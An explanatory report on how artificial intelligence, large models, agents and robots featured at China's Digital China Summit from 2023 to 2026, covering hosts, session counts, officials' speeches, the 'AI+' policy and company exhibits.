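# Artificial intelligence and large-model sessions at the Digital China Summit

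## How the summit works and where AI appears in it

The Digital China Summit is a yearly conference and exhibition in Fuzhou, the capital of Fujian province in southeast China. Several national ministries and the provincial government host it. "Digital China" is the state's programme for digitising the economy, government and public services. At the summit, officials report on that programme and companies show what they have built for it. In 2023, artificial intelligence was one of many fields at the summit. By the ninth summit, in April 2026, the exhibition had a separate AI section, and more than a fifth of the sub-forums and thematic exchanges had AI in their titles.

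The summit began in 2018 with the approval of the Communist Party's Central Committee, according to the organisers' official 2026 programme, 数字中国建设峰会 (2026). Fuzhou's connection to the summit comes from Digital Fujian, a provincial scheme that Xi Jinping started while he was an official in the province. Fujian's Party secretary told visiting company heads in 2023 that the national programme grew out of that scheme, according to a report in the local newspaper 海峡都市报, *第六届数字中国建设峰会开幕* (2023).

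The organisers give the summit four purposes: to release policy, show recent achievements, exchange experience in e-government and the digital economy, and cooperate with partners from around the world. Much of the cooperation is investment in Fujian. Companies signed 455 projects worth 228 billion yuan (about $31.5 billion) in 2025, according to the Fujian Provincial People's Government (2025). China Daily's *Fuzhou hosting sixth Digital China Summit* (2023) described nearly 2,000 projects from the first five summits as signed. A day later, Deng (2023), in *Digital China Summit starts up in Fuzhou*, gave the same number as "signed and implemented". Neither report separates signed contracts from money actually spent, so such totals need to be read with care.

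### The parts of the summit

The opening ceremony and main forum of the 2026 summit shared a two-hour block on the morning of 29 April. The organisers also scheduled 53 other meetings. Thirty-three were sub-forums, usually half a day long, each with its own host and theme. The data and industry authorities called five special meetings on narrow subjects such as industrial parks. The remaining fifteen were thematic exchanges and seminars, whose hosts included associations, research institutes and companies as well as ministries.

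Ecosystem conferences, each led by one company for its customers and suppliers, are not among these 53. They can be large. China Unicom, one of the three state telecom operators, planned for more than 1,500 guests in 2026. The Fujian Provincial People's Government counted four ecosystem conferences that year, from China Telecom, China Unicom, China Mobile and the equipment maker Huawei, and described them all as meetings on subfields of AI. That description overstates the focus on AI, since Huawei alone scheduled three separate conferences, one of them about its HarmonyOS operating system.

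The exhibition lasts longer than the talks. In 2026 it ran from 28 April to 4 May in five halls, with a planned core area of 56,000 square metres. Its layout is one of the clearer signs of AI's rise. The organisers planned the 2024 halls around headings from the 2023 national plan for Digital China, according to their prospectus, 数字中国建设峰会's *第七届数字中国建设成果展览会* (2024). The Digital China Summit Organizing Committee's *The 8th Digital China Summit opened in Fuzhou, Fujian* (2025) lists four main headings for 2025 that were much the same, including "consolidating the digital foundation". In 2026 one of the five headings was "AI-Driven Innovation", for large models and embodied AI.

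An innovation contest runs alongside the summit, and its 2026 finals began on 10 April. The contest grew from nine tracks in 2023 to fifteen in 2026. One track is for AI, and its organisers asked for entries that run on Chinese-made computing hardware. Another is for schoolchildren's AI robots. Side events include twenty "Dialogue with the Future" meetings, mostly in Fuzhou's historic houses, and evening discussions on boats on the Min River.

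### Who hosts it

Six bodies hosted the 2023 summit. Xinhua's *China holds summit to boost digital development* (2023) puts the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) first. The CAC is the internet regulator and the lead authority on generative AI services. After it come:

- the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency;
- the Ministry of Science and Technology, which steers state research;
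- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees manufacturing, telecoms and software;
- the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which acts as the state's shareholder in large central companies such as China Mobile;
- the Fujian provincial government, whose offices do much of the organising.

By 2026 the list of hosts was shorter and in a different order: the National Development and Reform Commission, the National Data Administration (NDA), the CAC, MIIT and Fujian. The central government created the NDA in 2023, under the commission, to run data policy, which covers how public bodies and companies share and trade data. It also took over the CAC's job of drafting plans for Digital China. The NDA first co-hosted the summit in 2024, at the seventh edition. Xinhua's *Annual summit on China's digital development to be held* (2024) reports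 that the NDA's head, Liu Liehong, introduced that edition as the first since the "optimization and adjustment of China's data work system". A year earlier Liu had come to Fuzhou as chairman of China Unicom.

In 2024 the NDA joined the list of hosts and MIIT dropped off. In 2025 MIIT came back, while the science ministry and the state-assets commission left. The state-assets commission still hosted a sub-forum in 2026, on digital transformation in companies. The order of names in Chinese official lists usually indicates who leads. If that holds here, the lead has passed from the internet regulator, the CAC, to the economic planners. The CAC, which also regulates generative AI, remains a co-host.

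### Four summits compared

The record of AI sessions from 2023 to 2025 consists mainly of press reports and company notices. The table lists the main sessions, with hosts in brackets where known.

| Summit | Dates | Theme | Sub-forums | Main AI sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth, 2023 | 27–28 April | Speeding up Digital China, advancing Chinese modernisation | 20 | AI sub-forum; AI ecosystem conference |
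| Seventh, 2024 | 24–25 May | Releasing the value of data, developing new quality productive forces | 13 | AI Ecosystem Conference (China Mobile); Intelligent-Computing Cloud Ecosystem Conference (China Telecom) |
| Eighth, 2025 | 29–30 April | 25 years of endeavour, a new chapter of Digital China: digital intelligence leading high-quality development | About 20 | Intelligent Cloud Ecosystem Conference (China Telecom); academicians' dialogue on large models |
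| Ninth, 2026 | 29–30 April | Accelerating innovation in digital and intelligent technologies, deepening the building of Digital China | 33 | Agent Innovation and Governance (CAC, MIIT); Large Models, AI Agents and Foreign-Related Law (Renmin University); AI Industry and New Industrialisation (MIIT); AI Ecosystem Conference (China Mobile) |

The 2024 theme includes "new quality productive forces", a Party phrase for growth that comes from advanced technology. The key word in the 2026 theme is *shuzhi*, which combines "digital" and "intelligent". The official English theme, as given in People's Daily's *Future Prospects of Digital & Intelligent Technologies* (2026), translates the word as "Digital Technologies", which leaves out "intelligent".

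The sub-forum column is less reliable than it looks. For 2023, Deng reports 20 sub-forums, one of them on AI, but Hu and Zhang (2023), in *Digital China Summit unfolds in Fuzhou*, report "twenty parallel sessions and two sub-forums". The 2025 figure comes from a notice the organisers published a month before the event (Digital China Summit, 2025). Part of the jump to 33 may be due to how events were labelled, since the provincial government counted more than 40 forums and events of all kinds in 2025, compared with 53 scheduled meetings in 2026.

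The AI ecosystem conferences go back to at least 2023. China Mobile held its 2024 conference alongside a 2,000-square-metre stand, which 福建日报's *中国移动乘“峰”逐浪 描绘“AI+”数字之美* (2024) called unprecedented for the company. China Telecom's cloud business renamed its conference from "intelligent-computing cloud" in 2024 to "intelligent cloud" in 2025 (天翼云, 2024; 天翼云, 2025).

### Counting AI in the 2026 programme

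The 2026 programme has a page for each session giving its title, host and format, so the AI sessions can be counted. A sub-forum or thematic exchange is included only if its title contains "AI", "artificial intelligence", "large model", "agent" or "embodied AI". The slogans that many hosts print beside the titles do not count, nor does *shuzhi*, which appears almost everywhere. Seminars count as thematic exchanges because the organisers group the two together. A joint session is counted under its first-named host.

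By this rule, 6 of the 33 sub-forums and 5 of the 15 thematic exchanges are AI sessions, for a total of 11 out of 48. None of the five special meetings would qualify.

| First-named host | Sub-forums | Thematic exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry or national regulator | Agent Innovation and Governance (CAC, MIIT) | AI Industry Development and New Industrialisation (MIIT) |
| State-owned company | Data-Driven Embodied AI Applications (China Unicom); AI+ Agriculture and Manufacturing (Sinomach); Fujian–Hong Kong Digital Economy, Medical Big Data and AI (Fujian Big Data Group, two universities and a medical society) | AI for Industrial Transformation and Government Efficiency (Inspur); Data × AI for Government and Business (CNKI and a Harbin district bureau) |
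| Private company | Digital China AI City (Huawei) | AI Opens a New Journey (Ant Group, a cultural-industry association and NetDragon) |
| University | Large Models, AI Agents and Foreign-Related Law (Renmin University) | |
| Association | | From Reliable Data to Trustworthy AI (China Information Association) |

Sinomach is a machinery group. Inspur makes servers, and CNKI runs China's main academic database. Both belong to state-controlled groups. Ant Group is the payments company behind Alipay, and NetDragon is a Fuzhou software firm.

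Companies lead seven of the eleven AI sessions. The contrast is sharper among the 33 sub-forums, where government bodies host 16, only one of them an AI session, and companies lead 13, four of them AI sessions. The NDA hosts or co-hosts eight of the 53 meetings, more than any other body, but none has AI in its title, so it does not appear in the table. At ministry level, only the CAC and MIIT host AI sessions. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, helps with the practical organisation of three of the eleven, including the sub-forum on agents.

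Companies led 13 of the 33 sub-forums, or about 39 per cent, but People's Daily reports a share of more than 55 per cent. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the newspaper also counted sessions that a company organised on behalf of a ministry or university, which would raise the share above half.

Counting sessions that mention AI only in their slogans would add three, for a total of 14 of 48. These are a session on encrypted computing from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, one on training digital talent from Tsinghua University, and the NDA's own exchange on datasets, whose slogan promises to support AI innovation. The word "data" appears in 14 of the same 48 titles, four of which also mention AI, so AI is slightly less common than data when only titles are counted.

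Counting sessions by title also misses AI content in sessions whose titles don't mention it. The Digital China Summit's *Exchange of Ideas Empowering an Era of Transformation* (2025) reports that the carmaker FAW unveiled an AI agent for running the whole group at a 2025 sub-forum on "enterprise management paradigms". FAW's 2026 successor session, on rebuilding enterprise management with data, is not in the count. The figure of 11 is therefore better read as the number of sessions that hosts labelled as AI than as a measure of how much AI was discussed.

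One visitor could attend only some of the sub-forums, because the organisers scheduled 18 of the 33, including four of the six on AI, for the afternoon of 29 April. The two with "agents" in their titles overlapped. The CAC and MIIT session was due to start at 13:45 in the main convention centre, and Renmin University's session on law at 13:30 in a different centre, in Changle district. China Mobile's AI conference was due to start at 14:00. The format leans towards announcements. All 33 sub-forums open with addresses by leaders, and only eight list a round table, including Renmin University's but not the CAC and MIIT session.

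The main forum, the summit's most prominent session, cannot be classified from the programme. The organisers left its moderator and agenda "subject to on-site arrangements", and a note at the foot of the pages warns that details throughout may change slightly. A few details in 数字中国建设峰会 already conflict. Huawei's conference on electric power, for example, starts at 16:00 in the timetable but at 15:30 on its own page. The eleven AI sessions are therefore those the organisers scheduled, which may differ from those held. Other reports are needed to establish what speakers said in them and in the main forum.

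## What officials have said about AI, and the "AI+" policy

Each summit opens with a speech from a national leader. The public record is mainly readouts, the summaries that state media publish, so a missing word may reflect an editor's choice as much as the speaker's. All the main speakers from 2023 to 2026 belonged to the Political Bureau, the Party's leadership body of some two dozen members. One of them, Ding Xuexiang, also sits on its Standing Committee, the Party's small top leadership group.

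### Four opening speeches

Li Shulei gave the 2023 speech as head of the Party's Publicity Department, which directs propaganda and the media. He listed AI with quantum information, integrated circuits and blockchain as key fields, and wanted research results to reach industry faster, according to Global Times' *Nation ramps up digital transformation with new products, services showcased* (2023). He also wanted the benefits of digital development to reach everyone more fairly. *Nation to beef up efforts on digital technologies* (Fan and Hu, 2023) reports his calls for digital infrastructure, home-grown core technologies and better data management. Neither account includes any remark by Li on AI safety, though CAC director Zhuang Rongwen raised data security at the same ceremony.

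Fujian Daily (2023) records that Zhuang was also one of Li's deputies, so a propaganda chief was a natural choice to speak at a summit that the CAC led. From 2024, the economic planners were first among the hosts, and the main speaker was always a vice-premier. The change of hosts probably explains the change in the speaker's office, although no official has given that as the reason.

Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, opened the 2024 summit on 24 May and spoke mainly about data. The long Chinese readout in 海峡都市报 (2024) has one clause on AI, a call to carry out the "AI+" action in depth. *Resources ramped up to build 'Digital China'* (Fan and Hu, 2024) reports that Ding also named AI and integrated circuits as fields that needed breakthroughs. The English readout, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier highlights high-quality development of digital economy* (2024), does not mention AI. The only reference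 to security in the three accounts concerns industrial supply chains.

Zhang Guoqing, who spoke on 29 April 2025, is also a vice-premier, but not a member of the Standing Committee. The Fujian provincial government (2025) reports that he urged research on, and use of, big data, AI and blockchain. He also wanted a national computing network and faster work on "AI Plus". He mentioned "security governance" only as one part of the rules for data, alongside property rights and revenue sharing. AI was still a supporting topic, and Xinhua's headline, *Chinese vice premier calls for integrated development of real, digital economies* (2025), does not mention it.

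Ding returned on 29 April 2026 and this time made AI the subject. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026) lists five demands:

- self-reliance, so that China's AI sector can withstand "any external pressure or attempts at suppression";
- development led by applications, with AI built into the real economy;
- closer coordination between companies along the AI industry chain;
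- open international cooperation on computing power, data and talent, and work on the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 proposal for international AI rules;
- AI that stays "safe and controllable", with stronger regulation so that it serves people and remains under human control.

Digital Watch's *China pushes AI self-reliance while expanding global cooperation* describes the pairing of self-reliance with openness as a dual approach to rising competition. The two are compatible if self-reliance means being able to carry on without foreign suppliers, but not if it means refusing to work with them. Nothing in the readout suggests such a refusal. Of the four speeches, this is the only one whose readout mentions control of AI itself, though it does not name a risk, a rule or a regulator.

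### "AI+" from work report to national policy

The Government Work Report is the premier's yearly address to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and it sets the government's tasks for the year. "AI+" first appeared in the report in March 2024. The name is modeled on "Internet Plus", a slogan from the 2015 report, and the idea is similar in that both apply a general technology in every sector. Ding repeated the phrase in Fuzhou less than three months later.

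The 2025 work report continued the action. It called for combining digital technology with China's strengths in manufacturing and its large market, and for wide use of large models, according to a commentary the Inner Mongolia Department of Education (2025) posted after that year's summit. Zhang's appeal for faster work on "AI Plus" came within two months of the report.

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, turned the slogan into a detailed policy, the Opinions on Deeply Implementing the "AI+" Action. "Opinions" of this kind instruct ministries and provinces but do not have the force of a statute. The stated aim, which Peking University quotes in a report on China's digital development, is to integrate AI with every part of the economy and society and so bring about a new "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society". The State Council named six areas:

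- science and technology;
- industry, including agriculture and services;
- consumption, meaning new products and services for households;
- public well-being, such as work, education and health care;
- governance, from city management to public security;
- global cooperation.

By 2027, new intelligent terminals, AI agents and similar applications are to reach an adoption rate of more than 70 per cent. Intelligent terminals are devices with AI built in, such as phones, computers and cars. The target concerns how widely people and organisations use AI, so a country could meet it without having the most capable models.

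At the summit, "AI+" appears more often in leaders' speeches than in session titles. Sinomach's sub-forum on agriculture and manufacturing, scheduled for 30 April, is the only one of the 48 sub-forums and thematic exchanges in the 2026 programme with the phrase in its title. Huawei also used it for its electric power conference on 29 April, subtitled "AI+, a leap in power intelligence". Xinhua's English readout of Ding's 2026 speech does not contain the phrase, but his demand for application-led development expresses the same policy, so counting uses of "AI+" would understate the policy's presence.

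### Liu Liehong's case for data

The NDA's head, Liu Liehong, regularly speaks about AI at the summit and argues that it cannot spread through the economy without usable data. He spoke at the 2023 main forum while still chairman of China Unicom. In 2024, as the agency's head, he called for data infrastructure, basic rules for data and smarter cities, but Fan and Hu's report from that year includes nothing from him on AI. In 2025 he called for more high-quality data and faster integration of data with AI. At another forum that year, according to a second article from the Fujian provincial government, he pointed to China's "lighthouse factories", plants judged to be the most advanced in intelligent manufacturing. China has more than 40 per cent of the world's total, which Liu took as evidence that data and AI were already working together.

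Liu made the case most fully in Beijing in March 2026, at the China Development Forum, a yearly meeting of officials and business leaders. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), he argued that AI was moving from general foundation models to industry-specific ones, and that good data from each industry was becoming critical to using them. A general model can learn a great deal from public text, but a model for a steelworks or a hospital also needs records from such places, few of which are public. Liu described agents, which can plan a task and keep working on it, as a new form of large-model use. He expected China's AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan (about $1.45 trillion) by the end of 2030.

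Some evidence suggests that usable data is scarce. A national survey released at the 2024 summit found that China generated 32.85 zettabytes of data in 2023 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes) but kept only 2.9 per cent of it. About 40 per cent of the data in storage had gone unused for a year. On data exchanges, where companies offer data for sale, 17.9 per cent of products were sold. Among the large companies surveyed, just 8.3 per cent had gained extra value by reusing data, according to 海峡都市报.

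These figures show waste, but they do not show that a shortage of data holds AI back. Much of what companies delete may be worthless for training. At the 2025 opening ceremony, Wang Guangqian, a vice-chairman of China's top political advisory body, named algorithms and computing power alongside data as the supports of AI, and called for breakthroughs in chips. Liu also has an institutional reason to stress data, because his agency controls it. He still has a point about industry models, which clearly need specialised records, but his account leaves out constraints that other agencies handle.

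### The "531" toolkit and the session on datasets

Liu set out the NDA's programme on 28 April 2026, the day before the opening ceremony, at a session hosted by the agency's research institute. He called it the "531" policy toolkit, with five levers, three supports and one priority. *拆解数字中国峰会*, from the data-industry newsletter 数据猿 (2026), lists the nine items by name only, so the explanations below are inferences from the usual meaning of the terms in Chinese data policy.

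Five levers:

- **Institutions:** rules on who may hold data, use it and earn money from it. Ding in 2024 and Zhang in 2025 both asked for these.
- **Facilities:** systems for storing, processing and exchanging data. One type is the "trusted data space", in which members share data under common rules. The city of Xiamen's has 419 members and has produced 132 applications.
- **Scenarios:** particular uses, such as checking cloth for faults, that give an organisation a reason to share or buy data.
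- **Market:** the trade in data, including the exchanges with so few completed sales in 2023.
- **Industry:** the companies that collect, clean, label and sell data.

Three supports:

- **Technology:** for example, methods of computing on encrypted data, so that its owner need not reveal it.
- **Talent:** people trained to manage and analyse data. The NDA's institute helped to organise Tsinghua University's 2026 sub-forum on this.
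- **Standards:** shared formats and definitions, without which data from two hospitals or two factories is hard to combine.

One priority:

- **Data for AI:** using data to support innovation in AI.

Eight of the nine items would make sense in a data policy unrelated to AI. Only the last connects the others to AI, the only technology Liu singled out in this way. The NDA seems to see AI as the most important source of demand for a data market it was already trying to build. Liu called 2026 the "year of releasing the value of data elements", which repeats most of the 2024 summit's theme.

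The NDA's exchange on high-quality datasets and data labelling, scheduled for the next afternoon, covered that priority. Labelling means adding tags to raw data, such as marking a tumour on a scan, so that a model can learn from it. The organisers gave the exchange the hall used that morning for the opening ceremony and main forum. The NDA's institute was to run it with China Telecom and China Electronics, a state-owned technology group, and the programme included keynotes, launches and a round table. A side event on datasets in state-owned companies overlapped with it. The innovation contest also had a labelling track, with finals in Minqing county on 15 April.

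In its yearly report on Digital China, *数字中国发展报告（2024年）*, the National Data Administration (2025) credits seven labelling bases with producing high-quality datasets that were already speeding up the development of Chinese large models. The programme has no definition or measure of high quality, so a count of datasets alone would be weak evidence of progress.

### A change of priority or of vocabulary

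Ding's two speeches are the most comparable because the speaker, occasion and lead host were the same. The table shows the 2024 readouts alongside the one from 2026.

| Subject | Ding in 2024 | Ding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | Independent innovation in digital technology, with breakthroughs in chips and AI | Independent innovation in AI |
| Use | Digital transformation of the economy and society; "AI+" | AI in the real economy |
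| Industry | Digital industry clusters; stronger supply chains | Coordination along the AI industry chain |
| Cooperation | Rules on cross-border data flows; a non-discriminatory digital economy | The Global AI Governance Initiative; computing power, data and talent |
| Data | Property rights, revenue sharing and a market for data | Mentioned only under international cooperation |
| Safety | Security of supply chains | Regulation and human control of AI |

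The first four rows support the sceptical view. In 2026 Ding asked of AI much the same things he had earlier asked of digital technology in general. Li and Zhang had also called for independent innovation. The 2024 summit's theme was data, so a speech mostly about data was to be expected and may understate how much leaders already cared about AI.

The differences in the last two rows are harder to explain as changes in wording. Reform of the data market, central in 2024, is absent from the 2026 readout, and human control of AI is new. Editing could explain some of this, since Xinhua's English readout in 2024 left out the Chinese version's mention of AI, but it is unlikely to explain a list of five demands that are all about AI.

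Coverage of the annual Digital China report also gave AI more prominence over time. Fujian Daily's 2023 summary covered 5G, patents and online government without mentioning AI, and 海峡都市报's short summary the next year also left it out. In the opening summary of the 2025 edition, the NDA estimated that about 250 million people in China used generative AI. In 2026 Xinhua put AI in its headline. *Report shows China leads in AI patents, digital economy booms* (2026) reports that China accounts for 60 per cent of the world's AI patents and has a core AI industry worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan. In April 2023 a vice-minister at MIIT had put the core industry at more than 500 billion yuan. The two agencies may define the core industry differently, but a gap that large probably reflects real growth.

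The State Council set its adoption target eight months before Ding's 2026 keynote in Fuzhou. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026) reports that it was his first appearance there in person.

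AI probably did become a higher priority, and the summit probably followed a decision the central government had already made. "AI+" was in the work report before Ding said it in Fuzhou, and it was national policy before AI became the subject of his keynote. It is less certain how far the priority extends to safety, because the only evidence in the speeches is one item in a list of five.

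## What companies presented, from large models to agents and robots

Most of the AI on show in 2023 recognised images or held simple conversations. By 2026 companies were presenting agents that carry out tasks, humanoid robots, and the computing hardware behind them. The exhibits ranged from paid services to early prototypes. Much of the public information about them comes from company staff or from newspaper features that read like advertising, so a named customer, a price or a user count is better evidence than a description of what a system can do.

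### From digital people to AI assistants

Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, brought to the 2023 exhibition a "digital human", a computer-generated figure capable of basic conversation. Such figures were already in limited use, with companies running them in livestreams around the clock, according to Global Times.

At its cloud conference the same week, China Telecom released version 2.0 of Xinghe, a large model for images rather than text. The first version served city management. The new one also covered logistics, security and factory inspection, and had around ten billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The feature in 海峡都市报 names no customer for the new version. China Telecom also introduced a computing platform for training models "like ChatGPT", which OpenAI had released five months earlier.

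Huawei's MindSpore, a software framework for building and training AI models, was named one of the summit's "ten hard-core technologies" that year. It was already available as open source. More than twenty experts chose the winners of the summit's three awards from 549 entries in three rounds, 海峡都市报 reported. The criteria for the "hard-core technologies" award favoured technologies that reduce China's dependence on foreign suppliers, and MindSpore fits them well as an alternative to American frameworks. The award does not measure how many developers use it.

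In 2024 the emphasis moved to assistants for the general public. Jing Xiandong, chairman and chief executive of Ant Group, told the main forum on 24 May that AI should become as convenient as paying by QR code. He presented three assistants:

- **Daily life:** an assistant inside Alipay that helps with food, travel, tickets and errands.
- **Medical visits:** An Zhen'er, a digital companion that guides patients through a trip to hospital.
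- **Finance:** Zhi Xiaobao, which offers market news and investor education.

Ant based this work on its own Bailing model, which had completed its filing with the regulator in 2023. The promotional feature in 福建日报 presents the assistants as services but gives no user numbers for them. It does report that by early May more than six million growers had received a credit limit through another Ant exhibit, a rural lending service that assesses farmers with data from several organisations while keeping that data private.

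China Mobile's AI conference and large "AI+" stand mixed finished products with demonstrations. The company presented versions of its Jiutian models for government, medicine, office work, finance and industry. Textile firms in Fujian were already using its fault-detection system, and solar-panel makers in Hebei and elsewhere used a similar one, according to 福建日报. A home robot that danced for visitors was closer to a demonstration. The simplest example of a finished product that year was a speech model from iFlytek, a voice-technology company. It removed filler words from recordings and wrote summaries, and anyone could buy it for 10 yuan (about $1.40) a month.

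### Open models, agents and computing clusters

China Telecom's main exhibit in 2025 was Xingchen, a large language model that the company had open-sourced. China Daily (2025) calls the open release rare for a state-owned enterprise and puts the model's size at trillions of parameters. China Telecom also reported more than 50 industry applications, in fields such as government, manufacturing and education. Xingchen is therefore in use, though the number of applications doesn't measure how heavily customers rely on it.

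China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, was one of the few company speakers on record as discussing risks. He named biased data, leaks of sensitive information and AI-generated disinformation. The company was still building a "dynamic security shield" to address these risks, with protections for infrastructure, algorithms and content.

iFlytek showed its Spark medical model at the same summit. Staff had it read a patient's record and draft a health plan, after which it telephoned the patient. If a reading was abnormal, the system would alert a doctor. The reporter for 海峡都市报 put "patient" in quotation marks, so the call was probably staged. Staff said the system could follow up every patient in a hospital, but the article names no hospital that was doing so. This was a demonstration of a product for sale. Inspur's industrial-internet company offered firmer numbers: a model trained with a cable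 manufacturer had raised productivity by 20 per cent and maintenance efficiency by 30 per cent. Both figures come from its own chairman.

Tencent's exhibits show the turn to agents. At its stand in 2025, its Hunyuan model turned visitors' rough sketches into paintings in the style of Van Gogh or Chinese ink art. A year later Tencent presented HY 3.0, a newer generation of Hunyuan, and a range of agents. Han Kaichuang, a Tencent vice-president, told People's Daily that AI had moved from "simple conversation to autonomous task execution". For example, a 2024 assistant might tell a user which train to catch, while an agent might also book the ticket. Reports from the summit do not describe a specific job that Tencent's agents did for a customer, so they show what Tencent was promoting more than what agents could reliably do.

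Huawei and Sugon, a maker of servers and supercomputers, showed the machines that large models need. These models run on many chips that constantly exchange data, and slow connections waste much of the chips' capacity. A "supernode" links the chips so closely that they work almost as one computer. *From Participants to Drivers* (2026), an article from the local news site fznews.com, lists two from Huawei, the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD for AI and the TaiShan 950 SuperPoD for general computing. Both are commercial products, but the article doesn't say where any were running.

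Sugon exhibited a supernode that fits 640 graphics processors into one cabinet and cools them by immersion in liquid. An engineer said this cut electricity costs by 30 to 40 per cent compared with air cooling. The system was already in use at the core node of the national supercomputing internet, a network through which users can rent computing time at centres across the country. Supernodes matter to the self-reliance that Ding Xuexiang called for that week because China has limited access to the most advanced American chips and can partly compensate by linking more of its own.

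The strongest example of AI in daily use in 2026 was lace inspection in Changle, a district of Fuzhou, where cameras check lace for holes and broken threads and software flags each fault. The platform behind the system connects more than 190 factories and 1,200 looms, according to 数据猿.

### Robots and Unitree's forecast

Humanoid robots sang at the 2025 summit and a robotic dog did backflips on stage. Photographs from the Fujian government (2025) show staff operating robots and a visitor interacting with a humanoid. The demonstrations showed movement and balance, which are hard to engineer but are not the same as useful work.

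China Mobile's 2026 coffee robot did less than its 2024 one but had a more ambitious purpose, so comparing the demonstrations alone could be misleading. The 2024 robot, a two-armed machine built for one job, ground the beans, brewed the coffee, served it and cleaned up. The 2026 robot picked up a cup, put it under a machine and pressed a button, but it is meant to lead to a general-purpose home robot, which would have to work in unfamiliar kitchens. China Mobile's product manager said it was "still at the proof-of-concept stage". Tesla also displayed a humanoid in 2026, according to the Gansu government's *China explores, develops better datasets for smarter digital future* (2026).

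At the 2026 main forum, Wang Xingxing, founder of the Hangzhou robot maker Unitree, said he expected robots to reach their "ChatGPT moment" soon. He defined this as the point when a robot can complete about 80 per cent of tasks in about 80 per cent of unfamiliar settings, working from spoken or written instructions. He expected this because, he argued, current AI can already solve the problems in any field with enough high-quality data.

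Wang had already described a version of the test in Shanghai in November 2025, according to City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* (2025). The test is less demanding than it sounds, because a robot that only just passed could fail at everything in the remaining fifth of settings and would then complete about 64 per cent of tasks overall.

His estimates of the timing have moved back and forth:

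| Date | Wang's estimate |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | "ChatGPT moment" within five years at the latest |
| February 2026 | Large-scale commercial use in three to five years, ten at most |
| April 2026, Fuzhou | "ChatGPT moment" soon |
| August 2026 | Two to three years at the fastest, five or even ten at the slowest |
| October 2026 | Possibly one to two years |

The February estimate, from TechNode (2026), concerns commercial use, which would normally come after a technical breakthrough. The August and October estimates are about the same event and were given only two months apart. Wang gave the longer August estimate a day after Unitree's shares rose 460 per cent on their first day of trading. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from*, reports that he also admitted the robots were less efficient than human workers and needed retraining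 for every new task. By October he was more optimistic because of OpenAI's GPT-6, which Unitree had been testing on its robots, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026).

This changes the argument he made in Fuzhou in April, when he said that existing AI was good enough and that data was what was missing. In October he said the missing piece was better AI. Both could be true, since a stronger general model may need less robot data to learn a task, but his forecast no longer depends on data alone.

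Wang also told the summit that Unitree had pilot projects in several factories. The fznews.com article describes the robots there as "fully integrated into the production process". That is hard to reconcile with his later statement, in October, that the robots were working in car factories but not on a large scale, because they still lacked efficiency and versatility. Sales are growing, which establishes demand for the robots but not that they can replace workers. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, the most of any company, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). In February the company expected to ship between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2026.

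### Who runs the company sessions

The organisers emphasised business participation in 2026. Companies hosted more than 55 per cent of the sub-forums, supplied more than 65 per cent of the speakers and made up nearly 75 per cent of delegates, up from 70 per cent of participants in 2025.

The first figure depends on how one counts the sub-forums. Companies led only 13 of the 33 in the Digital China Summit programme, but 14 of the government sessions belong to four series, such as "digital economy" and "digital society". If each series counts once, the total falls to 23, the number fznews.com gives, and the company share rises to 57 per cent. This explains the official figure better than the idea that it included sessions companies organised for ministries.

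State-owned enterprises, including State Grid, China Railway, China Mobile and FAW, led 11 of the 13 company-led sub-forums. Huawei and Ant Group led the other two, becoming the first private companies to host a sub-forum at the summit. The 55 per cent therefore reflects a shift from ministries towards companies, most of them state-owned.

Huawei's Digital China AI City sub-forum, held on the evening of 28 April, focused on the "urban intelligent agent", a system that combines a city's data and computing power to help run public services. The speakers included the Party secretary of Xiamen and a deputy head of the NDA, according to Zhang (2026), in *数字中国AI CITY分论坛*. Guangzhou and Wuhan presented showcase projects, Huawei released version 2.0 of its AI City architecture, and 15 partners joined it in an alliance. City governments are the natural buyers of such systems, so the evening was both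 a policy forum and a sales event. Zhang gives no figures on whether services in either city had improved.

Huawei's cloud business promoted the same architecture at a side event the next day and was franker about the obstacles. Xia Guohuan, who heads its government-services unit, named inconsistent planning, too little computing power and agents that were not yet secure and trustworthy enough, Huanqiu reported. He offered Huawei's cloud as the remedy, but more computing power will not make agents secure and trustworthy.

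Ant led two sessions on 30 April. The morning sub-forum, "From Data Silos to Emergent Intelligence", was held with Zhejiang University and covered computing on encrypted data, which could let two hospitals, for example, train a joint model without showing each other their records. Ant had announced its system for this at the 2024 summit and aimed to keep the cost below 5 per cent of the value of the data exchanged. The afternoon exchange, which the maker of Rokid smart glasses helped to organise, was broader. In the exhibition, Ant used the label "Data+AI" for products including Afu, a health app, and Lingguang, which builds a small interactive application from a one-sentence request.

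### What the deal figures mean

Totals from earlier summits put the 228 billion yuan of projects that Fujian reported in 2025 in context:

| Summit | Projects | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 565 | 299 billion yuan |
| 2023 | 52 (key projects only) | 58.1 billion yuan |
| 2024 | 421 | 203 billion yuan |
| 2025 | 455 | 228 billion yuan |

Deals have not risen steadily as AI has become more prominent at the summit. Officials pointed out that the 2025 total was 12 per cent higher than in 2024, but it was about a quarter below the 2022 total China Daily reported. The 2023 row, from Xinhua's *6th Digital China Summit bears fruit* (2023), covers only selected projects, so it is not comparable with the others.

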